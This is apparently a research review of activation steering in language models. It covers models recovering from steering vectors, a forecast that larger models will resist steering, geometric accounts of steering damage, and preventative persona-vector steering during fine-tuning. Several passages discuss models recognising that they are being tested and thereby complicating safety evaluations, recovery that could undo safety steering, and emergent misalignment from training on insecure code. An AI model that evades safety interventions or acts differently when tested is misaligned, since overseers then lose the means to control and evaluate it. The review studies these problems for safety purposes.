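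They did find features that contribute to restarts. Setting 26 of them to zero reduced recoveries from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features of similar activity didn't reduce them at all. About half of the 26 were no more active in off-topic text than in relevant text, so the set doesn't detect only digression. In a repeat on 20 new questions, zeroing the whole set reduced recoveries from 5.0% to 3.8%, or from 12 answers to 9. These counts are too small to confirm the effect.

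A prompt telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect. With it, the model restarted in 31.7% of answers and recovered in 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same.

### What a weak response does to the price of steering

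Recovery reduces the loss of coherence when the vector is unwanted, but at the measured rate it can't reduce it much. Even if each recovery added 75 points to an answer's score, recoveries in 3.8% of answers would raise the average by less than 3 points, so they are unlikely to explain the large gap in coherence between the 8B and 70B models under Auto Steer. Some recoveries may also go unmentioned in the answer. McKenzie and colleagues tried to measure these with a second judge but didn't rely on it, because the answers it rated highest averaged 8.2 out of 10 on its own ratings and 3.3 on a human reader's.

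Recovery is a failure when the steering is wanted. McKenzie and colleagues warn that it could undo ITI and similar safety methods, since the model can't distinguish a helpful vector from a harmful one. The risk seems to depend on the feature being steered. They left out abstract features, such as a tendency to decline requests diplomatically, because models struggle to recognise that kind of steering as abnormal. Models may also fail to correct steering that makes their answers less flattering, because such answers don't look like digressions.

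A weak response of any kind can reverse the ranking of two models, as in the earlier invented example about flattery, but only if damage grows faster than the effect. Suppose that steering at strength 1 reduces flattery by 30 points in a small model and 10 points in a large one, and lowers their MMLU scores by 3 points and 1 point respectively. If the reduction in flattery is proportional to strength, the large model needs strength 3 to match the small one. It then loses 3 MMLU points, the same as the small model, if damage is also proportional to strength, but 9 points if damage grows with the square of the strength. With squared damage, the small model also does better under a fixed budget like Raj's. If each model may lose 3 MMLU points, flattery falls by 30 points in the small model and only about 17 in the large one.

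Bas and Novak (2025) give some reason to expect damage to grow faster than the steering effect. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, expression of the trait peaked at a low or moderate strength and then declined, while coherence kept falling as strength increased. A model that responds too little may therefore never reach the target, because more strength past the peak weakens the behaviour and causes further damage.

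The measured results don't yet show such a reversal. If effects grow in proportion to strength, the Llama 2 curve implies that the 70B model needs about 2.6 times the 7B model's strength for the same change in refusal. Hao and colleagues found a useful range about three times as wide in Llama 3 70B as in the 8B version. These two factors nearly cancel, as they would if the larger model were about as tolerant of steering as the smaller one but responded at proportionally higher strengths. The figures come from different models and behaviours, so this is only a rough consistency check.

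### The prediction that steering will stop working

The forum post *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes a more pessimistic forecast. It argues that steering has to be strong enough that the model doesn't recover, but weak enough that it can still function. If more capable models recover from stronger steering but are no harder to break, the range of usable strengths will shrink and eventually disappear. That would matter for researchers who use steering to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

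The author had Claude, Anthropic's model, run a small experiment on the Gemma 3 family. Claude asked each model what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon) while steering it with the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in the same sentence. It tested capability with five short Python problems. Smaller models could be steered into answering "owl" while still solving enough of the problems, but the larger ones became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. On two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, the range of steering strengths that produced a wrong answer while preserving enough capability also narrowed with size across the three smallest models.

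Taken at face value, this is the worst equal-effect result for large models, because no steering strength achieves the effect without too much loss of capability or coherence. But the evidence is very thin, since each vector came from a single contrast, there were three questions, and one failed Python problem moves the capability score by 20 points. In the discussion below the post, the author suspects that larger models resist mainly because they recall facts through more layers and with more redundancy. If so, false facts would be unusually hard to steer towards, and the result would be weaker evidence about traits such as honesty or flattery. The author also concedes that inexpert steering may explain some of the difficulty.

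Larger experiments don't reproduce the closed window. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Qwen2.5 32B to the targeted wrong answer about a fifth of the time, nearly as often as they did with the 7B version. Gemma 2 27B responded most strongly of the large models that Wu and colleagues steered, although their neutral prompts had no correct answer for steering to override.

Several commenters on the post blame the steering method for larger models' resistance. One suggests that larger models arrange their activations in more complex patterns, so moving them in a straight line by adding a vector produces activations unlike any the model normally computes. If so, better vectors might restore control. Another recommends steering at more layers, and reports no clear limit in Gemma 3 models up to 12B with their own method, which works through the model's weights. The post's author accepts that better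 methods may help, but thinks safety work would be in a weak position if it depended on finding a new one for each generation of models. A third commenter attributes the resistance to self-repair, the tendency of later layers to compensate for disturbances in earlier ones, which would affect any method that intervenes early enough.

The "soon" in the forecast is based mainly on an analogy. The author notes that models first showed signs of recognising tests in March 2024 and were seriously complicating safety evaluations within about two years, and thinks resistance to steering could develop as quickly. McKenzie and colleagues measured recovery in five models, all from 2024, so their results can't show whether recovery has become more common since.

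## Geometric explanations of steering damage

Adding a steering vector changes the direction and length of an activation. Researchers have proposed that this harms a model because the new activation is unlike those the model produced in training, because the vector disturbs directions the model uses for other tasks, or because the change in length is itself harmful. All three proposals can explain why stronger steering does more damage. Only the second, that the vector overlaps with directions used for other tasks, gives a clear reason to expect less damage in larger models, and the few relevant measurements conflict.

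### How far a vector turns an activation

The simplest case is a steering vector perpendicular to the activation. This is a reasonable starting point because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, typically within about 1° of a right angle in Llama 2 7B.

The old activation and the added vector then form the short sides of a right-angled triangle, and the new activation is the long side. If ρ is the relative strength,

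angle turned = arctan(ρ)

new length / old length = √(1 + ρ²)

At a relative strength of 0.2, the activation turns by about 11° and becomes about 1.02 times as long (√1.04). The last column of the table gives the alignment, the cosine of the angle between the new activation and the steering vector. It is 0 when the two are at right angles and 1 when they point the same way.

| Relative strength | Turn | Increase in length | Alignment |
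|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11° | 2% | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 22° | 8% | 0.37 |
| 0.58 | 30° | 15% | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 41% | 0.71 |

Weak steering therefore changes almost only the activation's direction. Doubling the relative strength from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the angle by which the activation turns but roughly quadruples the increase in its length.

In the earlier invented example, a vector at strength 2 had a relative strength of 0.4 in a small model and 0.2 in a large one. By the same arithmetic, it turns the small model's activations by 22° and the large model's by 11°.

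One fixed vector also turns different tokens of the same text by different amounts. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, derive the relative strength that moves an activation from a starting alignment c to a target alignment γ:

relative strength = γ × √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c

Raising an activation's alignment with the steering vector to 0.5 takes a relative strength of 0.58 if the activation starts at right angles to the vector. It takes 0.37 if the starting alignment is 0.2, and 0.77 if it is −0.2.

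Activations also differ in length from token to token. At the last token of a prompt, the standard deviation of activation length was 6 to 9% of the mean in six of the seven models that Aparin and Gaintseva measured, but 53% in Gemma 2 9B. Among the Llama chat models, it rose only from 6% at 1B to 9% at 70B. Architecture seems to affect this variation far more than size does.

### Activations outside the trained range

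Ordinary text produces activations in only a small part of the space of possible ones, and training prepares a model's later layers for that part. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, propose that those layers decode an activation less reliably the further steering carries it away. They model the reliability at strength m with a curve that never exceeds 1:

reliability = (1 + (m − m₀)² / L)^(−p)

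Here m₀ is the strength at which reliability peaks, L sets how far steering can go before reliability drops much, and p sets how steeply it drops. Xu and colleagues use separate values of all three for positive and negative strengths. In their model, the general quality of the output depends only on reliability. The steered behaviour depends on reliability multiplied by a term proportional to strength.

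As a hypothetical example, let m₀ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, and measure the behavioural effect as strength times reliability.

| Strength | Reliability lost | Behavioural effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.47 |
| 1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.80 |

Doubling the steering strength from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the loss by 3.4 but the effect by only 1.7. Above strength 2, the effect declines, much as Bas and Novak saw in Llama 3.1 8B.

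A model that responds weakly to steering does not necessarily lose more reliability for the same change in behaviour, because the loss also depends on L. Suppose a large model responds half as strongly as a small one per unit of strength, but its L is four times as large because its activations are twice as long. It then needs twice the strength for the same effect and loses the same amount of reliability. The formula is therefore consistent with large models doing better, worse or equally well, and it does not determine how L should change with size.

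Xu and colleagues tested the formula on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each prompt, they prepared one answer showing the target concept and another showing its opposite. They measured the model's preference by the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and its general quality, which they call utility, by their combined probability. Across steering strengths, the curves explained more than 95% of the variation in most settings. The shapes were much the same when they trained small updates to the model's weights and scaled those up or down, so the pattern isn't specific to steering vectors.

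The close fit is weaker evidence for the explanation than it looks. Each preference curve has up to nine adjustable parameters, and the input to the formula is steering strength, not a measured distance from ordinary activations. Many smooth curves with a peak would fit well, whatever caused the decline. The utility measure also falls when a model writes a good answer that differs from both prepared ones, and the formula leaves out any recovery later in the answer.

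The analysis led Xu and colleagues to a better vector, trained to widen the gap between the two answers while keeping both probable. They compared it with a simple difference of averages, using a score from 0 to 2 that combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency. With no change in model size, the trained vector raised the score from 1.06 to 1.65 in Gemma and from 1.00 to 1.65 in Qwen. Xu and colleagues concede that ordinary activations may not form a well-structured region in extremely large models.

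### The separate effect of length

Aparin and Gaintseva tested how much of a concept lies in an activation's direction and how much in its length. They trained linear classifiers to recognise truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the full activations, from activations rescaled to length 1, and from the lengths alone. In Llama 3.1 70B, the classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews were 91.2% accurate with full activations, 91.0% with rescaled activations and 52.4% with lengths alone. Results were similar for the other models and datasets, where classifiers using only length were about as accurate as guessing.

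The length of the activations still affected the text. A second experiment turned every activation to a chosen alignment at a layer three quarters of the way through the model, then multiplied its length by a factor between 0.9 and 1.2. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia passages as a multiple of the unsteered level, averaged over all seven models.

| Alignment | Length × 0.9 | Length unchanged | Length × 1.2 |
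|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Rotating an activation toward the steering vector at a fixed length shrinks the component perpendicular to that vector. At an alignment of 0.7, this component keeps only 71% of its original length. Plain addition leaves the component unchanged and makes the whole activation longer. At the same alignment, lengthening the activation by 20% nearly halved perplexity, while scores for the steered behaviour stayed within 2.5 points of each other across all the lengths.

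Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that extra length leaves more capacity for the other information a token carries. But Llama and Qwen models rescale each activation to a standard size before it reaches any attention head or perceptron, so a longer activation doesn't give those components a stronger signal. Extra length does make later additions to the residual stream relatively smaller, which may explain its effect.

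Changing the length made almost no difference at alignments of 0.3 or less, where someone might want to run the model. It mattered mostly where the model was already unusable. There, perplexity was 84 times the normal level instead of 152 times, and the text is unreadable at either level.

### Overlap with directions used for other tasks

A push of a given size can do more damage in some directions than in others. Aparin and Gaintseva found some evidence of this by holding length and alignment fixed and turning the rest of the activation by about 11°. Perplexity rose by 15 to 21% when they turned it in random directions, and by 32 to 43% in directions along which activations normally vary a lot. They tried only two directions of each kind, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

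Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) turn this idea into a method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. If f is the direction of some other feature, steering changes that feature's value by the dot product of f with (new activation − old activation). They define collateral damage as the average squared change over all features other than the target. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so they estimate this average from how activations vary on ordinary text. If the mean squared activation is 9 along one axis and 1 along another, a shift of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the estimated damage along the first and 0.01 along the second.

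Their method, COAST, fixes both the length of the activation and its final alignment with the steering vector. Many activations meet those two conditions, just as many places on a globe share a latitude. Simple rotation moves the original activation to the nearest of these. COAST starts there and moves along the latitude in small steps that each lower the estimated collateral damage. If every direction were equally damaging, COAST would give the same result as simple rotation. The extra calculation slows text generation by 0.9 to 4%.

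In tests on four chat models from 3B to 14B, Nguyen and colleagues report up to 20% better accuracy than plain addition at the same rate of steering success. They measured steering success on a safety benchmark and capability as the average over six benchmarks with 100 questions each. In Gemma 2 9B, plain addition reduced performance by 10 to 20% at steering success rates of 30 to 40%.

Avoiding overlap seems to account for very little of that advantage. The next table compares COAST with simple rotation, averaged over angles from 0° to 180°.

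| Model | Steering success, rotation | Steering success, COAST | Accuracy, rotation | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |

The accuracies differ by at most 0.3 points, which is too little to detect with 600 questions. Unlike plain addition, rotation sets each token's alignment directly and preserves its length. One or both of these differences probably explain most of the 20%. Setting the alignment directly is the more likely reason, since Aparin and Gaintseva found that restoring the original length after plain addition changed the results very little.

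Nguyen and colleagues also found that collateral damage in Qwen2.5 14B correlated negatively with accuracy on all six benchmarks, with coefficients below −0.9. But stronger steering both raises collateral damage and lowers accuracy, so almost any quantity that grows with steering strength would correlate with accuracy, including the distance the activation moved.

### Which behaviours change together

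Overlap should cause unintended changes in other behaviours. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured these changes in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as being concise, showing initiative and admitting uncertainty, and steered Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B towards each behaviour for which they had a working vector. They tested each vector on 96 prompts at five strengths, none of which raised perplexity by more than 20%. A judge model rated each answer for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

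Between 33 and 50% of the tested pairs were coupled, meaning that steering one behaviour detectably changed the other. The median change among coupled pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. The largest change in Gemma 3 4B was 1.09 points, when steering the model to give clear explanations of its policies also made it show more initiative. In a small control test, random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so side effects evidently depend on the vector's direction.

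These couplings are not all damage. A single pattern, in which answers became more elaborate or more terse, accounted for about 64% of the variation, and a user may want a longer explanation. The ratings are also uncertain for some behaviours. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but a human rater's ordering of the answers met the researchers' standard for agreement on only 4 of 15 behaviours.

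Similarity between steering vectors predicted the couplings poorly, and even the best version of that measure explained at most 23% of the variation in behaviours held out of the fit. One reason is that two behaviours often affect each other in opposite directions. Steering Gemma 3 4B to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Such reversals occurred in 18 to 26% of the pairs in which each behaviour affected the other. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one a researcher adds, so it can't predict both results.

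Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how later layers change a steering vector. They used only unsteered text to fit a linear map from the steered layer to a layer four or five further on, then compared the transformed vector with directions that indicate each behaviour at that later layer. For the 10% of side effects it predicted would be largest, the method got the direction of change right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. An account of overlap therefore has to include what later layers do to the vector, which the geometry at the steered layer does not capture.

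### Do larger models have more room for separate directions?

A wider model represents each token with more numbers, so it could in principle keep its features further apart, and a steering vector for one feature would disturb the others less. *Angular Steering* tentatively suggests a similar explanation for why its 3B models became incoherent at rotation angles that larger models tolerated.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) expresses this idea mathematically, though it studies prediction error rather than steering. Language models represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so some feature directions must overlap. Liu and colleagues trained a small network to compress lists of up to 10,240 features into far fewer numbers and then reconstruct them. When the network represented all the features at once, the squared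 overlap between their directions and the reconstruction error both fell in proportion to 1/width. They report that four families of open language models match these predictions.

For steering, this predicts only a modest benefit from scale. Llama 2 represents each token with 4,096 numbers at 7B and 8,192 at 70B. The width only doubles because much of the increase in size comes from extra layers. Ten times the parameters would therefore halve the squared overlap between a steering vector and a typical unrelated feature. The total disturbance across features would also halve if both models represented the same number of features, but it would not change if the larger model represented twice as many.

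The prediction also applies only to accidental overlap. Honesty and accuracy probably share a direction because they occur together in text, and extra width creates no pressure to separate them. Nguyen and colleagues likewise point out that features cluster, so steering towards a cluster disturbs many features at once.

Measurements at equal raw strength partly fit the hypothesis. Larger models usually wrote more coherently, but longer activation vectors would produce the same result, and Llama 3 70B lost more accuracy on MMLU than Llama 3 8B.

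Ong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Gemma 3 12B had coupled behaviours in 49% of tested pairs, compared with 33% for Gemma 3 4B, and the smallest effect the experiment could detect was about the same in both. However, the maximum steering strength, which varied by behaviour, was between 0.02 and 0.1 in the 12B model and between 0.008 and 0.06 in the 4B model. Side effects are more likely to appear over a wider range. The wider range could equally mean that the 12B model tolerated stronger steering before its perplexity rose by 20%, but Ong and colleagues caution against comparing effect sizes across models.

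Aparin and Gaintseva compare models at equal alignment by rotating activations, which removes the problem of length because rotation leaves it unchanged. These are the increases in perplexity, again as multiples of the unsteered level.

| Alignment | Average of all seven models | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 19.2 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 453.1 |

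The 70B model did slightly better than average at the weakest setting and much worse at the strong ones, which is the opposite of what separate directions should have produced. If each model counts equally in the average, the other six had a mean increase of about 6 times at an alignment of 0.5, a third of the 70B model's.

Part of the gap may come from the use of ratios. A large model usually starts with lower perplexity, so the same final perplexity is a larger multiple of its starting value. If steering raised a small model's perplexity from 12 to 120 and a large model's from 4 to 120, their text would be equally improbable, but the increases would be 10-fold and 30-fold. Equal alignment also doesn't guarantee an equal change in behaviour. Yu and colleagues' more favourable MMLU results for Llama 3.1 70B come from relative strengths of at most 0.4, where the differences in perplexity are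 also small.

Testing the hypothesis properly would require language models that differ only in width. Liu and colleagues varied width alone, but in a small artificial network that they did not steer. The Pythia language models that Billa steered come fairly close, because their developers trained every size on the same data in the same order. However, the larger Pythia models generally have more layers as well as greater width, and Billa measured how strongly the models responded to steering but not the damage it caused. Turning the activations of each Pythia model to the same alignment and then measuring behaviour and perplexity would at least remove differences in training data from the comparison.

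## Preventative steering during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, specialised set of examples, which can teach it unwanted behaviours. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. The finished model runs unsteered, so it avoids the damage that a vector does while a model is generating text. In 7B and 8B models, most measurements show little effect on MMLU. However, the method can also stop a model from learning what it was meant to learn, and in the clearest comparison of two sizes, the larger model lost more of that intended learning.

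### Extracting a persona vector

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy. Their software extracts one from a description of the trait.

Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, used the same procedure for several traits. For evil, they had Qwen2.5 7B answer each question under two system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation). One told the model that it was an evil assistant and added an instruction such as to prioritise cruelty, while the other told it that it was a helpful assistant. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for evil. The researchers kept a question only if the first answer scored at least 50 and the second scored below 50, which removes cases where the model ignored the instruction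 to be evil. They then averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers:

persona vector = average activation in trait answers − average activation in ordinary answers

This gives one vector per layer. The main difference from CAA is that the activations come from whole answers instead of a single answer letter.

Inference-time steering, the alternative to preventative steering, subtracts the vector whenever the fine-tuned model generates text. This suppresses a trait the model has already learned.

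### Why adding evil makes a model less evil

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training text. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model would predict some malicious text best if its activations lay 4 units along the evil direction, and that they start at 0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the 4 units. If the steering vector supplies 4 during training, the weights don't need to supply any. If it supplies 6, training changes the weights to offset the extra 2, and the activations end up at −2 once the vector is removed.

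Grant and colleagues looked for this push in Qwen2.5 7B. For each activation, they calculated the direction of change that would lower the loss fastest, and took its cosine with the evil vector. On evil training text the average cosine was +0.012, so training was pushing the model towards evil. When they added the evil vector at strength 2, the average was −0.021, so training was pushing the model away from evil. When they added a random vector of the same length instead, training pushed against that vector, but the push towards evil didn't reverse.

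One experiment tested whether the push matters by forcing its sign during training, without steering the model. After one pass through the evil data, the model scored 90.0 for evil with normal training and 0.5 when the push was forced to point away from evil. When the push was forced towards evil on harmless data, the model scored 97.7.

But the push along this one direction is only part of the mechanism. When Grant and colleagues removed it instead of reversing it, an undefended model still reached an evil score of 89.6. Under preventative steering, removing it raised the score from 23.6 to 43.2, which weakened the defence but did not eliminate it.

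A common explanation of the method is that the vector makes the bad text less surprising, so the model has less to learn from it. If so, the loss should be lower while the vector is present, but Grant and colleagues found this only at strengths up to 1. The loss was lowest at strength 0.75, and at strength 2 it was 3.97, higher than the 3.70 without steering. The defence still improved as strength increased, with the evil score after training falling from 63 at strength 1 to 33 at strength 2 and 3 at strength 9.

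The chain rule of calculus connects the loss to the push. The vector acts at every token, so

change in total loss per unit of strength = sum over tokens of (gradient · vector)

where the gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The loss bottoms out at the strength where the summed push along the vector changes sign. Beyond that strength, the vector supplies more of the trait than the text calls for, and training works against it, as in the example with 6 units.

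The finished models fit this account. With the vector removed, the steered model's activations were 7.0 units further from evil than the original model's, while the undefended model's were 5.7 units closer to it. Preventative steering can therefore also reduce a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues first made a model strongly evil and then trained it further on the same data. Its final evil score was 61 points lower when this further training used the vector than when it did not.

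Another possible explanation is that the model learns to be evil only when its activations are unusual, and behaves normally once that cue is gone. If so, any vector would work. But a random vector left 98% of the undefended model's evil score in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%, so this explains little of the effect. It may explain some of the rest, because evil scores fell further when the researchers tested the models under a different system prompt from the one used in training.

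### The two costs at equal effect

Chen, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on data that elicits evil, sycophancy or hallucination, and on flawed answers in ordinary subjects such as medicine. They concluded that both uses of the vector suppress the traits, but that preventative steering preserves capability better.

They later ran a test with Qwen2.5 7B that comes close to an equal-effect comparison. They suspected that learning new facts could make a model hallucinate more, because new facts resemble inventions in that the model would not previously have written either. They wrote 1,000 facts that postdated the model's training data, turned each into 20 short conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then steered against hallucination in both ways, at all layers, until the hallucination score returned to its original level of about 20 out of 100.

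| Qwen2.5 7B | Steering strength | New facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | none | 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | none | 93% |
| Vector subtracted at inference | 2.0 | 37% |
| Vector added during training | 1.25 | 79% |

For the same reduction in hallucination, inference-time steering lowered accuracy on the new facts by 56 points, and preventative steering lowered it by 14. Inference-time steering also substantially reduced MMLU accuracy, while preventative steering preserved it at every strength tested.

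Steering at inference and preventative steering may reduce recall of new facts in different ways. A vector against hallucination plausibly makes a model less likely to state unfamiliar facts, and new facts are the least familiar. A model steered at inference may still store them and recall them once the steering stops, whereas a fact that preventative steering kept out of the weights is not there to recall.

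MMLU is also a fairer test of preventative steering than of CAA, because any damage from preventative steering is in the weights and affects every token.

### The dispute over MMLU

The developers originally claimed that preventative steering caused "little-to-no degradation" in capability, as measured by MMLU. One reader doubted that their plots showed this. In a plot for the trait "evil", steering at a strength of 1.0 lowered the trait score from about 90 to 50, but it also lowered MMLU accuracy from about 58% to 50%.

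An 8-point loss would be large for half the desired effect, but it is unclear from the reader's comment whether the plot showed preventative or inference-time steering. The loss would contradict the claim if it came from preventative steering, and support the developers' case for that method if it came from inference-time steering. Inference-time steering seems more likely, because the developers found that it caused large MMLU losses in the test with new facts, while preventative steering caused none. But that test used a hallucination vector, so it doesn't rule out a loss from preventative steering with the evil vector.

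Another reader asked whether preventative steering would harm a model trained on good data. One of the developers answered with a preliminary test in which they fine-tuned a model on correct medical answers while adding the evil vector at strength 3.0. That strength was enough to eliminate evil when the model was trained on bad medical answers.

| Model | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 72.4% |
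| Fine-tuned without steering | 68.8% |
| Fine-tuned with the evil vector | 72.3% |

Steering avoided the 3.6-point loss that ordinary fine-tuning had caused, but it didn't make this model more capable than the original. The model's error rate on medical questions fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering, which suggests that steering didn't avoid the loss by preventing the model from learning.

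The developers then tested Qwen2.5 7B more fully on correct medical answers and on answers the model had written itself, which should teach it nothing new. MMLU accuracy barely changed in either case, but sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero, even though neither dataset encouraged them. This is the overshoot from the example above. It is welcome for these traits, but it could be a problem with a vector that also contains something useful, such as a willingness to answer uncertain questions.

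### Useful learning that steering blocks

A model can keep its general knowledge and still fail to learn what the fine-tuning was meant to teach. Grant and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the evil data in capital letters. A perfectly selective defence would let the model learn to write in capitals without becoming evil.

They compared preventative steering with inoculation prompting, a similar method that uses a prompt instead of a vector. The prompt instructs the model to misbehave during training and is removed afterwards. They chose settings at which the two methods blocked roughly the same amount of capitalisation.

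| Qwen2.5 7B | Evil score | Text in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.9 | 99.4% |
| Preventative steering, strength 2 | 37.5 | 50.8% |
| Inoculation prompting, three prompts | 31.5 | 54.8% |

Each method reduced evil behavior by about two thirds, but also reduced a harmless habit of writing in capitals by nearly half. At strength 3 or more, steering prevented nearly all of the evil behavior but also blocked the use of capitals, a loss that would not show up in an MMLU score.

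In other work, preventative steering has improved learning. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on FoQA, a set of questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. They added an evil vector at several strengths during fine-tuning and repeated each setting five times.

| Strength of the evil vector | FoQA accuracy |
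|---|---|
| 0 | 40.7% |
| 1 | 42.5% |
| 2 | 45.1% |
| 3 | 47.4% |
| 5 | 48.9% |

The gain is many times larger than the variation between runs, which was about 1 point or less. Inoculation prompting reached 43.2%. Kaczér and colleagues don't know why steering with an evil vector would help a model read Faroese. They suggest it may discourage the model from memorising its training examples, and warn that the effect could be specific to their setup. On a second harmless task, arithmetic with the meanings of the operators swapped, steering made no consistent difference.

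The results were very different with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from their scores. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on arithmetic word problems, with three runs per setting. Without steering, accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. With the evil vector at strength 1, it stayed at 66%, and at strength 5 it fell to 38%. With inoculation prompting, it reached 91%, the same as without steering.

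This is probably because the steered model has to produce its own training data in reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning supplies the correct text even when the vector badly disrupts the model's predictions. In reinforcement learning, a disrupted model writes few good answers, so it has little to learn from. The loss of capability and coherence that steering causes at inference then occurs during training and persists in the weights. None of these studies repeated the experiment on a larger model, so it is unknown whether better coherence under steering would protect a larger model from this effect.

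### An audit from 7B to 14B

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) repeated the developers' procedure on the developers' two original models and added Qwen2.5 14B. They fine-tuned each model on data that elicits sycophancy or hallucination, using steering strengths from 0 to 3. Without steering, the fine-tuned models showed these traits at levels of 89 to 100%.

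| Model | MMLU, all strengths and both traits | Sycophancy left at strength 3 | Hallucination left at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6 to 70.3% | 59.8% | 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.0 to 62.9% | 27.9% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 74.7 to 76.2% | 76.4% | 70.0% |

For any one model and trait, MMLU accuracy varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths, and coherence stayed flat or rose slightly. Llama's wider range spans both traits, so the choice of training data must have affected its score more than steering did. These results support the developers' claim about capability, at least for the two traits Tang and colleagues tested.

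Even at the highest steering strength, most of the trait remained in five of the six cases. A method that changes little can easily leave MMLU scores unchanged, so these results don't show how much removing the traits completely would degrade the models. Like ordinary steering, the method also affected behaviour it didn't target, changing how often the models refused harmful requests.

The audit provides little evidence about the effect of scale. MMLU accuracy was stable at both 7B and 14B, so the audit can't show whether a larger model loses less. The larger Qwen kept more of its sycophancy than the smaller one but slightly less of its hallucination. Each result comes from a single run. Tang and colleagues placed the vector in the 14B model at the same relative depth as in the 7B model, without searching for the best layer, so layer choice may explain the 14B model's weak response on sycophancy.

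The audit also does not compare the costs of the two methods, because Tang and colleagues subtracted the vectors at inference from the original models, not from the fine-tuned ones. Trait levels fell below 6%, and coherence stayed above 89% except in Llama under hallucination steering, where it dropped to 40%. But the original models had trait levels of only 4 to 34% before steering, so inference-time steering had much less to suppress.

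### Preventative steering at 32B and 70B

Kaczér and colleagues repeated their main experiment at 7B and 32B. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on four datasets: code with hidden security flaws, and subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. They wanted to prevent this while still letting the model learn the narrow task.

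The table shows their results averaged over the four datasets. The first two measures are relative to an undefended model of the same size. Preventative steering used an evil vector at strength 5 in both models.

| Measure | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread prevented, steering | 97% | 98% |
| Spread prevented, inoculation prompting | 42% | 80% |
| Narrow task retained, steering | 53% | 24% |
| Narrow task retained, inoculation prompting | 93% | 66% |
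| Incoherent general answers, no defence | 18.1% | 7.7% |
| Incoherent general answers, steering | 4.1% | 0.2% |
| Incoherent general answers, inoculation prompting | 14.0% | 6.1% |

The 7B and 32B models both wrote more coherently after preventative steering than after undefended fine-tuning, and the 32B model was almost never incoherent. But the 32B model retained less than half as much of the narrow task as the 7B model, with about the same protection. The gap was widest on medical advice, where the 7B model retained 57% of the task and the 32B model retained 5%.

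The effect is too close to its ceiling for a reliable equal-effect comparison, although the result appears to go against the larger model. When a model has lost 98% of the unwanted behaviour, we can't tell from that figure whether the vector was stronger than necessary. Kaczér and colleagues chose strength 5 after trying several values at 7B, then used it unchanged at 32B. On medical advice, strength 1.5 prevented 93% of the spread in the 7B model, which still retained 96% of the narrow task. A weaker vector might also have done less damage to the 32B model.

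It is also debatable whether losing this narrow task is a cost, since the task was to give bad advice and a vector for evil might be expected to block that. Kaczér and colleagues count it as a loss because a fine-tuning provider wants to know whether a defence interferes with what its customers are trying to teach. Their results on harmless tasks suggest that steering interferes much less when the task is unrelated to the trait.

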